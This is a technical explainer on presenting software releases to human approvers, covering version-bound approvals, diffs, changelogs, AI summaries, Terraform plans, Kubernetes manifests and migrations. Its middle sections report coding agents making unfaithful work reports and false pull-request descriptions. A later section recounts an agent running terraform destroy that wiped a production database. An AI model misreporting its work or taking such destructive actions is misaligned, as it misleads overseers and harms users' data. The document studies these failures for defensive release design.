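environment:  production
deploy:       sha256:e08b…   built from 9be47d1
replacing:    sha256:41c7…   built from a1f3c20
approved:     14:02
expires:      14:17
```

If someone rebuilds the image or adds a commit, the first digest changes and the approval should lapse. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) applies the same principle to test results. Each result belongs to one version of an artifact, and a corrected candidate gets a new identity and a new test.

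The approval should usually lapse when the second digest changes too. Suppose a colleague deploys the double-charge hotfix at 14:08. The approver agreed to replace a1f3c20, and deploying her release now would remove a fix that didn't exist when she approved it. If the colleague had instead deployed the first ten of the 23 changes, she would already have accepted the remaining 13, and the end result would be the one she approved. A busy team might reasonably keep the approval in that case to avoid asking her repeatedly.

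Putting a time limit on approvals catches some of this, but only roughly. An approval that expires after 15 minutes could still remove the hotfix at 14:09, while one that expires overnight may still be sound the next morning if nothing has changed. A time limit on the approval request is different. According to an older manual for GitHub's self-hosted edition, a job fails if nobody approves it within 30 days, and a busy service could go through many versions in that time. This limit clears away abandoned requests but doesn't check whether the list of changes is still correct.

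*Loop Engineering* writes its rule for a valid approval as a formula, which in words is:

valid = trusted approver AND same target AND same version AND permitted action AND not already used AND still fresh

The "not already used" condition matters after a rollback. Suppose 9be47d1 goes out at 14:05, fails, and the team restores a1f3c20 at 14:10. Both digests in the record match again and the approval hasn't expired, so without this condition someone could deploy the broken release again using the first approval. Evidence can also go stale when the target branch changes. In an example from the study, a new commit had voided an earlier approval, and about an hour later the reviewing agent found that the automatic checks still referred to an earlier state of the target branch. It stopped instead of relying on the passing results.

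Approving a branch by name is riskier still. When a program asks GitHub to deploy a branch that is behind the main codebase, GitHub by default tries to merge the main codebase into it first. The program gets back a merge commit instead of a deployment and has to ask again. If someone asked to deploy the hotfix branch by name in a repository that allows this merge, the second request could deploy the one-line fix along with all 23 other changes.

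### A gate that checks the version

DocSpring's *Approval Workflow* describes how its gate enforces the link between an approval and a commit hash. After the tests pass, the pipeline sends the gate a request containing the commit hash and the branch. The gate can check with GitHub whether that commit is the latest on the branch, or only whether the branch contains it. Once an administrator has approved, the pipeline requests a build through the gate. The gate inserts the approved hash into a naming pattern and compares the result with the image name of every service in the release. If a name doesn't match, the build stops with the error "Image tag does not match approved commit". The later deployment step must also belong to a release that the gate has linked to the approval.

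This check would stop someone from getting 9be47d1 approved and then deploying an image tagged with a different commit. But it reads the image's tag, not its digest, so anyone with permission to publish images could attach the approved tag to different contents.

The administrator can't check the image digest because approval comes before the build, when no digest exists yet. If the build fails, the pipeline can retry it under the same approval until the approval expires, and the retry might use a newer base image. A team could fix both problems by building first, asking for approval of the finished image, and deploying that image without rebuilding it.

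DocSpring's gate checks releases before and during deployment. The system in *Loop Engineering* also checks them afterwards, matching the build to the approved commit and then confirming that the intended version is running and healthy. It does this only in a test environment, because people control its production releases. *Loop Engineering* acknowledges that the state could change between a check and the action that follows it.

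DocSpring's documented request record has no field for the version being replaced. If a colleague deployed the double-charge fix while the payments approval was still valid, the commit being released would still match the approved one, 9be47d1, and the gate would let the release remove the fix.

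## How can code changes be shown to an approver?

Once a pipeline has identified the 23 changes in the payments release, it has to present them to an approver who has ten minutes. It could show her the full diff, the list of merged changes with their authors and reviewers, a changelog (a readable list of the changes in a release), or a summary that puts the riskiest changes first.

The length of the diff is hard to guess because changes vary so much in size. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,000 pull requests from public projects, each containing a known bug. The median pull request changed 189 lines. If all 23 payments changes were that size, the approver would have about 4,300 changed lines to read.

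| Form | Reading for the payments release | What it tends to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Full diff | About 4,300 changed lines | Which lines matter, and effects that depend on anything outside the diff |
| List of merged changes | 23 titles with names | Anything the titles leave out |
| Changelog | Perhaps a dozen lines | Anything the titles leave out, and whole categories of change |
| Summary ordered by risk | One page | Whatever the ranking puts too low |

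### The full diff

To read the whole diff in ten minutes, the approver would have to get through seven lines a second. Even if she managed that, she might miss the change that replaces the database, which could be as small as this:

```diff
  database "payments":
-   encrypted: false
+   encrypted: true
```

A team can encrypt some cloud databases only when creating them. If the team edits the code to turn on encryption for an existing one, the infrastructure tool destroys that database and creates a new, encrypted one. The diff shows the old and new settings but not that the database will be destroyed.

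She might also be tired by the time she reaches them. Rahman, Codabux and Roy write in *Does Order Matter?* (2026) that GitHub and similar tools list changed files alphabetically by default. They cite an earlier experiment in which 106 participants were 64% more likely to detect a bug in the first file than in the last. If the payments team keeps its application code in a folder called `app` and its infrastructure files in `infra`, the database changes are listed after all the application code.

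The idea that people find fewer defects in larger diffs is old. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes a 2015 study by Bosu and colleagues in which the share of useful review comments was lower for changes that touched more files. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* cites other work that found large diffs made reviewers worse at detecting defects. That research covered changes written by people, mostly before coding agents existed.

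More recent results support part of it. Rahman and colleagues analysed 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects and found that each additional file reduced the odds of reviewers commenting on any given file by about 8.7%. Compounded over 20 extra files, this means a file in a 25-file pull request has roughly a sixth of the odds of getting a comment that it would have in a 5-file one.

Their results on bugs are messier. Files from pull requests with about ten files had the lowest bug rate, around 35%. The rate was close to 60% for pull requests with two or three files and for those with more than 20. The researchers suggest that very small changes may give reviewers too little context. But they counted a file as buggy if the next pull request changed it in a bug-fixing commit, a definition that covers 57% of the files in the study, and the effects were small. The study is better evidence that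 attention thins out than that smaller changes are safer.

The benchmark in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* measures detection more directly, because it records whether an AI reviewer found one specific bug. The odds of catching the bug fell by about 41% for each standard-deviation increase in the size of the change (on a logarithmic scale). Each additional kind of change in the same pull request, such as tests or configuration alongside source code, lowered the odds by about 20%. These are associations, but AI reviewers don't get tired, so human fatigue can't be the whole reason large diffs are hard to review.

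The AI reviewers also had 2.6 times higher odds of catching a bug that was visible in the diff itself than one that required project knowledge, other files or running the code. In two private industrial repositories, only 22.8% of the bugs were visible in the diff. The database replacement is not visible there, because a reader has to know how the cloud provider treats the encryption setting.

Both studies covered single pull requests, and neither included anyone approving a release. The decline probably continues for release diffs, because they are larger than most pull requests and mix more kinds of change.

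### The list of merged changes

A list of 23 titles takes a minute or two to read, and the approver can open any change that worries her. But she may miss a risky change if its title doesn't worry her, and the title of the encryption change wouldn't.

Showing the author's name helps an approver, though less than it used to. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Interviewees described using the author's seniority, expertise and record to judge how closely to look, which doesn't work when they can't tell how much of the work the author did. One developer now gives every pull request the scrutiny he would give an intern's. Phoning the author is also a weaker backup than it was, because 49% of survey respondents said authors who couldn't explain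 their own change had become more common since AI-assisted authoring, against 26% who said less common.

An approver who is shown a reviewer's name, or a tick saying "reviewed", needs to know what counts as a review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in a GitHub dataset received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that did happen. Human review may be becoming more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near 14% by early 2026, about the same as for human-written ones. But the developer who had invoked the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of the agents' pull requests. Agents' changes get independent review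 more often than people's if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less often if the developer counts as the author.

A team can avoid settling that argument if the list shows whether another person reviewed each change, or only the person who ran the agent, or only an AI system. All 23 payments changes have an approval, and the team thinks of them all as reviewed. Suppose the records show that only an AI reviewer approved #831, which retries failed card payments, and that only the developers who ran the agents approved #825 and #829. An approver would especially want to know this about #831, because a badly written retry can charge a customer twice.

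### How changelogs inherit mistakes

Many teams already generate changelogs, so it's tempting to paste one into the approval request. The usual method depends on how developers label their commits. Under the Conventional Commits specification, which *Conventional Commit Classification using Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering* (2026) explains, each message starts with a type, then an optional scope, then a short description. Three of the payments changes might have these messages:

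```
fix(refunds): correct rounding
feat(reports): add settlement date column
chore(database): encrypt payments storage
```

The changelog tool collects the messages between two versions, reads the type of each one, and prints the descriptions under a heading for that type. Teams often leave out types such as `chore` and `test`, because customers don't care about them. The approver would then see this:

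```
Features
  reports: add settlement date column
Fixes
  refunds: correct rounding
```

The database replacement is missing, and the migration looks like a reporting feature. The tool worked correctly. It did not read the diff, so it could only repeat what the authors wrote and drop what the team had configured it to drop.

Tools that use the titles of merged pull requests instead, grouped by label, have the same problem. The titles can also be out of date, because engineers usually write them when opening the pull request, and reviewers may then ask for revisions. If a change called "Tidy refund settings" is revised to also change the refund limit before it is merged, the changelog will still list it as tidying.

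Better labels would help, but developers disagree about which type a commit should have, according to *ComBeautify* (2026), which also notes that the specification defines only two types, `feat` and `fix`. Software isn't yet reliable at assigning types either. In *CommitSuite* (2026), GPT-4.1 scored about 0.6 out of 1 at sorting commits into ten types, and classifiers often mistook performance improvements and bug fixes for refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does). GPT-4.1 is an old model, and a newer one may do better.

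Even published release notes, which somebody has usually edited, leave things out. In *ReleaseEval*, Meng, Ren and Visser (2025) had three experts rate 1,000 of them on a five-point scale. The notes scored 4.74 for organisation and 4.33 for conciseness, but only 3.85 for completeness, the lowest of the four ratings. That's reasonable for customers, who want the highlights, but an approver needs a complete list because a change nobody thought worth mentioning could be the one that matters.

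### How AI systems write summaries

An AI summary can draw on the code itself, which a changelog can't. A program gives a language model material from the release and asks it to describe each change or the whole release. The choice of material makes a large difference. Meng and colleagues tried three inputs: the commit messages, the messages together with the branching structure that links the commits, and the code diffs. Models did best with the messages and structure. They did worst with the diffs, which are detailed and long, averaging 1,348 tokens (word fragments) in the dataset, compared with 14 for commit messages.

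The experiment doesn't settle which input is best for an approver. It used open models of modest size by today's standards, and the automatic scoring rewarded overlap with the projects' published notes, so a model would have gained nothing by mentioning a database replacement that those notes had omitted.

*SmartNote* (2025) describes a release note generator that combines code, commits and pull request details, and scores each commit for significance so that the important ones come first. In its evaluations, the output matched or beat an off-the-shelf changelog tool and the projects' own notes. An approver might like a significance score, but a change's significance to users is different from its danger to production. Turning on encryption, for example, would mean nothing to most customers but could still cause an outage.

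*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) advises builders of coding agents to have the agents reason over the full set of changes instead of stitching commit messages together. The same advice applies to release summaries. A model that reads only the 23 titles will write a smooth summary with the same gaps as the changelog, and the approver may not be able to tell from the summary that anything is missing.

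### How often descriptions are wrong

Most descriptions that agents write for their pull requests match the code reasonably well. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found consistently high similarity in meaning between agents' descriptions and their diffs. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked for mismatches in 23,247 pull requests from five agents. They scored each description on whether its length suited the size of the change, whether the kinds of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording fitted the type of task. By that measure, 406 descriptions (1.7%) were badly mismatched. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

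They then classified 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by hand. In 45.4%, the agent claimed changes it hadn't made. In 22.0%, it left out significant changes, and 18.8% were placeholders or boilerplate.

The 1.7% is probably too high for a release approver because maintainers merged only 115 of the 406, so about 0.6% of the merged pull requests had a flagged description. Many of the rest were probably unfinished proposals, since the researchers advise reviewers to look for empty diffs and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". The figure is probably also too low, because the scoring method caught only 55% of the mismatched descriptions in a hand-labelled sample. It would also have missed the database change. Suppose a coding agent wrote #815 and described it as "Turns on encryption for the payments database. Existing data is unaffected." The length is fine, the agent did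 edit the database file, and the wording suits the task, but the second sentence, which matters most to the approver, is false.

Claims about results go wrong far more often. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the benchmark, compared 435 reports that agents gave developers during their work with the record of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had made and then retracted when challenged, 69.3% overstated success. In one case, an agent added code to create some missing database tables and said this fixed the problem. The code existed, but it discarded every instruction it was supposed to run, and the developer hit the same errors after restarting.

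The gap between 1.7% and 37% comes largely from what the researchers counted. The 1.7% covers descriptions that clearly don't fit their diffs, while the 37% covers any unsupported statement in a longer chat report, including statements about tests. Chat reports aren't pull request descriptions, so 37% isn't an estimate for the nine agent-written changes in the payments release. But agents do write "all tests pass" in pull requests, and a diff can't confirm it. In an example from *AgentSWE* (2026), the model GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output for both of its test cases, although the final file differed from every version it had run. An approval page should therefore take test results from the pipeline and never from the author's description.

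Newman and colleagues' survey suggests why people might become less careful. Since AI-assisted authoring, descriptions seem to have become fuller without the code becoming more reliable. In the survey, 47% of developers said that descriptions lacking context had become rarer, while 20% said they had become more common. However, 40% said they encountered subtly incorrect code more often, while 26% said they encountered it less often.

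### When the same system writes the code and the description

The agent that wrote #815 believed that turning on encryption leaves the data alone, and both its edit and its description followed from that belief. Comparing the description with the agent's intentions would not reveal the mistake, because both rested on the same false belief. A person can make this mistake too, but a team might well use the same model, or a closely related one, to summarise the release, and that model may share the belief.

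A summariser can also repeat an error in the text it reads. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* describes a task from the browser-testing project Selenium in which every model accepted a buggy condition because the pull request description and a code comment both described behaviour that the code did not implement. An AI reviewer that relies on the pull request author's account repeats that account while appearing to give a second opinion.

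There is little evidence that using a different model for the summary would help. The benchmark team pooled reviews from three runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, and also pooled reviews from three different models. Of the bugs that people had found before merging, the single run caught 65.6%, three runs of the same model caught 68.0%, and the three different models caught 66.8%. The differences are small, and the test is only indirect evidence about shared beliefs, because the models were looking for bugs in existing projects rather than checking code that one of them had written.

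Changing what the summariser reads looks more promising. It could describe each diff without seeing the author's description, and a second step could compare the two accounts and flag disagreements. Withholding the description would prevent the failure seen in the Selenium task, but not errors that both models make independently. To avoid those, the summariser needs evidence that no language model wrote, such as the infrastructure plan or a test log.

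The 2026 study of unfaithful reports partly supports this. Its detector, built on GPT-6 Astra, checked each report against the record of the agent's work, using a list of known ways that reports go wrong. It scored 93.06% on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, about 13 points higher than the same model given a one-line request to find unfaithful claims. The list and the test reports came from the same collection of conversations, so a team's own results could be lower. A team would also have to keep the agents' work records, which many probably discard after the merge.

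In Newman and colleagues' survey of developers, 79% used AI to understand pull requests, and 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. A summary only has to describe the release and put its changes in order. Whether an AI system should also judge the release is a separate question.

### Putting the riskiest changes first

In the survey, 57% of respondents asked how they now divide their attention said they had become more selective about what they look at within a pull request, and 25% of those asked about their AI use had AI prioritise changes for them. A release page can do some of this sorting with simple rules. It can identify a database migration by a file in the migrations folder, move a change to the top if its infrastructure plan contains "replace" or "destroy", and move a change up if it alters the list of libraries or lacks a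 human review.

Rules are predictable and easy to check, and the author's wording doesn't affect them, but they miss whatever nobody wrote a rule for. A language model can catch some of what they miss, for instance by noticing that #816 caches exchange rates and that refunds use those rates. It's safest to let the model move a change up the order but never down, so that a persuasive description can't get a migration ranked lower.

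Changes ranked near the bottom get less attention, as the experiment on first and last files would predict. A wrong ranking may be worse than alphabetical order, because approvers may take a ranking as advice. Every change should therefore stay on the page, with its title and a link.

### An approval page for the payments release

In this page for the running example, every number starting with # links to that change's diff.

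```
PAYMENTS SERVICE to PRODUCTION                      23 changes
Deploy      9be47d1   sha256:e08b…
Replacing   a1f3c20   sha256:41c7…            Open full diff

1. DESTROYS AND RECREATES THE PRODUCTION DATABASE
   #815  Encrypt payments database storage (agent)
         Plan:    replace database "payments"
         Author:  "Existing data is unaffected."
         CONFLICT between the plan and the author's description
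         Copy of payment records: none recorded
         Reviewed by Joris

2. CHANGES THE STRUCTURE OF STORED DATA
   #823  Add settlement date column
         Acts on the database that #815 replaces
         Written by Lena, reviewed by Amir

3. NO INDEPENDENT HUMAN REVIEW
   #831  Retry failed card payments (agent)
         Approved only by an AI reviewer
   #825  Handle empty bank response (agent)
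         Approved only by the person who ran the agent
   #829  Update test data (agent)
         Approved only by the person who ran the agent

4. PAYMENT LOGIC, BANK CALLS AND LIBRARIES
   #811  Fix refund rounding
   #812  Update currency library
   #810  Add timeout to bank client
   #817  Rename retry settings
         * #831 reads the renamed settings
   #816  Cache exchange rates
         * Refunds may use a rate up to an hour old
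   #819  Update web framework

5. OTHER CHANGES
   #809  Log declined cards by reason
   #814  Remove unused invoice template (agent)
   #820  Correct VAT label on receipts
   #821  Simplify refund form
   #822  Remove old logging code (agent)
   #826  Sort payment history by date
   #827  Show refund status to support staff
   #830  Shorten receipt emails
   #828  Fix duplicate log entries
   Tests only, all by agents: #818  #824  #832

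CHECKED
   Tests pass on 9be47d1, using an empty test database

NOT CHECKED
   - Whether anyone can restore the payment records
   - Whether #823 runs before or after #815
   - Whether production's settings use the new names in #817
   - Which system packages differ between the two images
   - Lines marked *, which an AI system wrote from the diffs
```

The first three groups hold five changes, so the approver has two minutes for each instead of 26 seconds. She probably won't need all that time. After reading the first entry, she can ask the team where the payment records will be while the database is gone. If nobody knows, she rejects the release, and the team can remove #815 and ship the rest.

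The heading for #815 comes from the plan, and the author's sentence appears beneath it so that the approver can see that the two disagree. Without that line, she might hear "existing data is unaffected" from the author on the phone and be reassured. The test results carry a qualification for a similar reason. The tests passed, but a green tick alone could mislead her because they ran on an empty database, which has no records to lose.

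"Not checked" is the part that teams are most likely to drop, because it looks bad and never gets shorter by itself. The program can fill in much of it by listing each check that the pipeline supports but didn't run for this release. It also has to list missing evidence. If the plan step fails, the first entry should read "No infrastructure plan available". Otherwise #815 would drop into group 5 under its harmless title, and the page would look the same as one for a release that doesn't change the database.

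## How can an infrastructure plan be shown to an approver?

The warning at the top of the payments approval page comes from an infrastructure plan. A whole plan is usually too long for the page, so a program has to pick out the lines that matter.

### What a plan contains

HashiCorp's Terraform creates and changes cloud resources to match text files that a team keeps in its repository. OpenTofu, an open-source fork, works in almost the same way. Both record the resources they manage in a state file. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform makes a plan by reading the current settings of the existing resources, comparing them with the files, and proposing actions that would make the resources match the files. Nothing changes until someone runs a separate command, `terraform apply`.

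Terraform marks each proposed action with a symbol. It also offers a machine-readable version of the plan, which has its own notation:

| Action | Symbol | Machine-readable form | Count in the summary line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create | `+` | `["create"]` | 1 to add |
| Update in place | `~` | `["update"]` | 1 to change |
| Replace | `-/+` or `+/-` | `["delete", "create"]` or `["create", "delete"]` | 1 to add and 1 to destroy |
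| Destroy | `-` | `["delete"]` | 1 to destroy |

Some values don't exist until the cloud provider has created the resource. In a sample Terraform plan from HashiCorp, a new resource's ID appears as `(known after apply)`. An approver can see that such a value will change, but the plan can't show what it will be.

### Three to add, 38 to change, 1 to destroy

Besides turning on encryption, #815 creates two alarms that watch the database. It also adds one line to a shared list of tags, the labels that teams use for things like cost reports. The team's files attach that list to every resource, so this one line causes 38 updates. The plan ends like this:

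```
Plan: 3 to add, 38 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

The three additions are the two alarms and the new, empty database. The one resource to be destroyed is the database that holds the payment records. A harmless release that added three alarms, retagged 38 resources and removed an old alarm would have the same summary line, so an approver who reads only that line is rubber-stamping.

Some tools show the approver little more than counts of the planned changes. In the forum thread *Terraform plan*, the summary message in Terraform's machine-readable output contains only these counts, not resource names. KodeKloud's training notes describe the counts as giving a quick sense of a change's scope. That is fair, but a change that is small in scope, such as replacing one database, can have very large consequences.

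The full plan does show the replacement:

```
  # aws_db_instance.payments must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "payments" {
      ~ endpoint          = "payments.example:5432" -> (known after apply)
      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true # forces replacement
        # (48 unchanged attributes hidden)
    }
```

Each tag update takes up about ten lines, so these six lines sit among roughly 400 others. Terraform lists resources by address, the name that identifies each one in the files, not by risk. An approver who has scrolled past a dozen identical tag updates may well scroll past the database too.

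She also can't reliably guess which edits are dangerous. The UK's Ministry of Justice publishes recovery instructions for a case in which removing a setting that can look unnecessary, the name of the snapshot the database was created from, led Terraform to replace the database with an empty one.

### Putting the database first

The machine-readable plan makes the dangerous item easy to find. The team saves the plan to a file, converts it to JSON (a structured text format that programs can read), and keeps only the resources whose actions include "delete":

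```
terraform plan -out=release.tfplan
terraform show -json release.tfplan > plan.json
jq -r '.resource_changes[]
       | select(.change.actions | any(. == "delete"))
       | [.address, .action_reason, (.change.replace_paths | tostring)]
       | @tsv' plan.json
```

For the payments release, this prints one line:

```
aws_db_instance.payments  replace_because_cannot_update  [["storage_encrypted"]]
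```

HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview* explains that the format represents a replacement as a deletion plus a creation so that a program can find every deletion by scanning for "delete". The second field gives the reason for the replacement, which here is that the cloud provider can't make the change to the existing database. The third names the setting that forced the replacement.

The format doesn't record which resources are stateful, meaning that they hold data nobody can rebuild from the files. The team has to list those types itself: databases, storage buckets, disks, and encryption keys, since losing a key can make the data unreadable. The program can then put deletions of stateful resources at the top, followed by other deletions, then updates to anything except tags, then new resources. It can collapse the tag updates into one line:

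```
INFRASTRUCTURE PLAN                        41 resources affected

DESTROYS STORED DATA
  aws_db_instance.payments    replace: delete, then create
    Forced by        storage_encrypted
    Existing size    310 GB
    Final snapshot   none, the files skip it

CREATES
  2 alarms

TAGS ONLY
  38 resources    + data-class = "restricted"       Show all
```

The size and the snapshot setting also come from the plan, which includes each resource's settings before and after the change. The snapshot line helps the approver judge whether the mistake would be recoverable, because the Ministry of Justice's procedure works only if the team hasn't told Terraform to skip the final snapshot.

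A scan for "delete" misses other important changes. An in-place update can stop a database's daily backups or open a private server to the internet, which is why such updates rank above new resources. OpenTofu's *JSON Output Format* also lists an action called "forget", which drops a resource from the state file but leaves it running. The program should also check the plan's `complete` field. If it's false, at least one more round of planning is expected, and the approver has seen only part of what will happen.

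### Long, redacted, noisy and stale plans

Many teams post the plan as a comment on the pull request, which is hard to do when the plan is long. Atlantis, an open-source tool that runs Terraform from pull request comments, splits a long plan over several comments and posts at most 100 by default. If the plan is longer still, Atlantis cuts from the top, on the reasoning that the important parts often come at the end. A plan ends with its summary line, so the entry for the database could be cut while the counts remain. Some home-made scripts instead keep the start of the plan, cut the text at 65,536 characters, the limit for a GitHub comment, and link to the full log. The payments plan would fit in one comment, but a plan for a company's whole network might not.

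Redaction hides some of what the approver needs. Terraform prints `(sensitive value)` in place of anything the team has marked as secret. If the team had marked the bank's address that way, she would see that it was changing but not see the new address.

The JSON version has the opposite problem, because it contains the real values and lists separately which ones a program should hide. A program that copied the before and after settings onto the approval page could publish a password. It's safer to print values only from a short list of harmless settings, such as storage size. The saved plan file also needs protecting because, according to HashiCorp's manual, it holds sensitive data in cleartext.

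A Terraform plan can also list changes that the apply doesn't make. *Terraform Plan shows changes that are not applied*, published by Spacelift, which sells a platform for running Terraform, describes this problem. A plan might list four changes when the apply makes only one, because Terraform couldn't rule out the other three in advance. If the same unneeded changes appear in every plan, approvers learn to skip them.

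Terraform also prints notices headed "Objects have changed outside of Terraform". IBM explains that the setting for ignoring differences doesn't silence them. The only way to silence them is to stop Terraform from checking the real resources, which HashiCorp warns can make the plan incomplete or incorrect. It is better to filter them with a program. The JSON lists outside changes in their own section and also lists the settings that contributed to the plan, so the program can show only the changes that may have affected the result.

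The approver may also be reading an old plan. Joris, who reviewed #815, may have seen a plan on the pull request, but HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* explains that nobody applies a plan made for code review. The pipeline makes a new plan after the merge, and the two can differ if production has changed in the meantime. The release approver needs to see the final saved plan, and the pipeline needs to apply that same file.

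Terraform has some protection against stale plans. A reply in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* explains that each new version of the state gets a higher serial number. A saved plan records the number it started from, and Terraform refuses to apply the plan if the number has since changed. This doesn't cover a change that someone makes on the cloud provider's website, because that doesn't create a new version of the state.

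HashiCorp recommends letting only one plan at a time wait for approval, because applying one invalidates any others made against the same state. Atlantis can also block an apply if the main codebase has changed since the plan was made, according to its *Command Requirements*. Both rules are sound, but in a busy repository they give approvers more new plans to read. A program can reduce this work by showing the approver only how the new plan differs from the one she last read.

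### How an unread plan deleted a course platform

*How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* describes how Alexey Grigorev lost the production database of DataTalks.Club, an online course platform he runs, in February 2026. He was adding a new website and had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, run Terraform. The agent advised keeping the website's infrastructure separate from the course platform's, but Grigorev combined them, which saved him perhaps $5–10 a month.

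In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalls that the first warning was a plan with about a hundred new resources when he expected five or six. His state file was still on his old laptop, so Terraform on the new one had no record of the existing resources and planned to build everything again. He noticed the number, but he had switched off the agent's permission checks and the agent was already applying the plan. By the time he stopped it, it had created some duplicates.

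The agent started deleting the duplicates individually while Grigorev copied over an archive of the old state file. He didn't notice that the agent had unpacked the archive over the current state. The agent then proposed `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything listed in the state file, as a cleaner way to finish. That sounded logical to him, and he let it run. The state file now described production, so Terraform deleted the servers, the network and the database, which held two and a half years of students' work. It also deleted the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

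Fortune (2026) attributed the root cause to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. Grigorev puts more weight on having let the agent handle planning, applying and destroying, which he says removed the last safety layer. Terraform normally shows a plan and waits for approval before destroying anything, but according to his timeline the command ran with automatic approval, so no one had to read a plan.

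A plan to destroy everything would have listed the production database, but Grigorev was expecting deletions, so reading the plan might not have been enough to catch the mistake. If one of the duplicates was a database built from the same files, it would have had the same address as the real one. Grigorev could have told them apart by ID or size, which is a good reason for the payments page to print "310 GB" beside the address.

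This was one person's project with no release gate, so we can't tell from it whether a second person would have caught the mistake. Several of Grigorev's fixes don't depend on anybody reading carefully. He now keeps backups outside Terraform's control and tests them by restoring one every night. He also turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS. If the payments team had turned on the Terraform setting, planning the release would have failed and the approver would not have received the request.

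### Rules that read the plan first

Deletion protection covers one resource at a time, while a policy rule can check every resource in a plan and send the exceptions to someone who understands them. Atlantis' *Conftest Policy Checking* describes how Atlantis runs a team's rules against each plan. If a rule fails, and the team also requires pull requests to be mergeable, Atlantis blocks the apply. The author can then fix the problem in a new commit, or a named owner of the rule can approve the exception.

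A rule for the payments database could look like this, in the style of the manual's own sample:

```
package main

stateful = {"aws_db_instance", "aws_s3_bucket", "aws_ebs_volume"}

deny[msg] {
    r := input.resource_changes[_]
    stateful[r.type]
    r.change.actions[_] == "delete"
    msg := sprintf("%s holds data and would be deleted", [r.address])
}
```

For #815, the rule produces one sentence, "aws_db_instance.payments holds data and would be deleted". Atlantis then holds the change until a database owner approves it. A team can require two such approvals and bar the author from giving one. The owner has only that deletion to investigate, and the release approver no longer has to find it among 400 lines of tags.

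The rules sit in the server's configuration, so an author can't loosen them in the same pull request that breaks them. Other tools offer similar checks. env zero's *Manage Approval Policies* describes checks that run after the plan and the cost estimate, and GitLab's *Atlantis Setup Guide for Infrastructure Deployments* includes a configuration template that turns on policy checks and requires an approval.

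A policy check can be skipped without the approver knowing. If a team's list of who may run which Atlantis commands omits the policy check, a plan that someone starts by hand succeeds without it. Teams can also set Atlantis to comment only when a check fails. With both settings, an approver who sees no comment can't tell whether the check passed or never ran, so the approval page should show which rules ran on this plan.

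Atlantis discards policy approvals whenever it makes a new plan, which is tiresome when plans are frequent. The sticky approvals option keeps them as long as the rule's output contains nothing new, so an approval can survive a change that the rule's message leaves out. Suppose a database owner approves the deletion of `aws_db_instance.payments` because Terraform will take a final snapshot first, and a later commit turns the snapshot off. The rule above would print the same sentence, so the approval would remain. Adding the snapshot setting to the message prevents this.

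### Rendered Kubernetes manifests

Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many servers, has no exact equivalent of a Terraform plan. Teams use manifests to describe what should run, and they often generate these from templates with tools such as Helm or Kustomize. A reviewer who sees only the template can't easily tell how many manifests a change affects.

Suppose a platform team keeps one template for 40 services, and someone changes the default memory limit:

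```diff
-  memory: {{ .Values.memory | default "512Mi" }}
+  memory: {{ .Values.memory | default "256Mi" }}
```

The edit to the template's default memory limit doesn't affect the nine services that set their own. It changes the manifests of the other 31, including a payments worker that normally uses 400 MiB and would start crashing. To find that out from the template, a reviewer would have to look up the settings of all 40 services.

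The remedy is to generate the manifests for both versions and compare the results. Some teams have their pipeline commit the generated manifests to a separate branch, so that an ordinary diff shows the real difference. The command `kubectl diff` compares new manifests with what is running in the cluster, as does the deployment tool Argo CD. Google Cloud Deploy's comparison tab, described earlier, does much the same against the deployed version. A page can then collapse identical edits, as it does for tags:

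```
31 manifests    memory limit 512Mi -> 256Mi
  Peak use is above the new limit:  payments-worker (400Mi)
```

The second line needs production measurements, which a text comparison doesn't include.

Comparing against the cluster catches changes made by hand, but it also picks up default values Kubernetes fills in, so it can be noisier than comparing two generated versions. Either method can fail to show clearly whether an object will be deleted. Kubernetes does not allow changes to certain fields of an existing object, such as the labels a deployment uses to find its containers. Some tools get around this by deleting the object and creating it again, but a text comparison would show only an edited label. If a manifest is removed, whether the object is deleted too depends on how the team has configured its deployment tool.

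The same ranking approach works here, with a different list of types. Requests for storage belong near the top because deleting one can delete the disk behind it. Namespaces, which Kubernetes uses to group objects and keep them apart, also belong there because deleting one deletes everything inside it.

### Database migrations

A migration also needs rendering. Developers often write one in the language of their web framework, which generates the SQL, the commands that the database runs. Change #823 might be a few lines in the repository that add a required field called `settlement_date`. The framework's command for printing the SQL, such as Django's `sqlmigrate`, would show the approver what the database is going to do:

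```sql
BEGIN;
ALTER TABLE payments ADD COLUMN settlement_date date;
UPDATE payments SET settlement_date = created_on + 2;
ALTER TABLE payments ALTER COLUMN settlement_date SET NOT NULL;
COMMIT;
```

An experienced engineer would worry about this change because it would stop card payments until the whole table had been updated. In PostgreSQL, a common database, the first `ALTER TABLE` blocks all other reads and writes to the table until `COMMIT`, and the `UPDATE` in between has to rewrite every payment. Adding an empty column would take only a moment.

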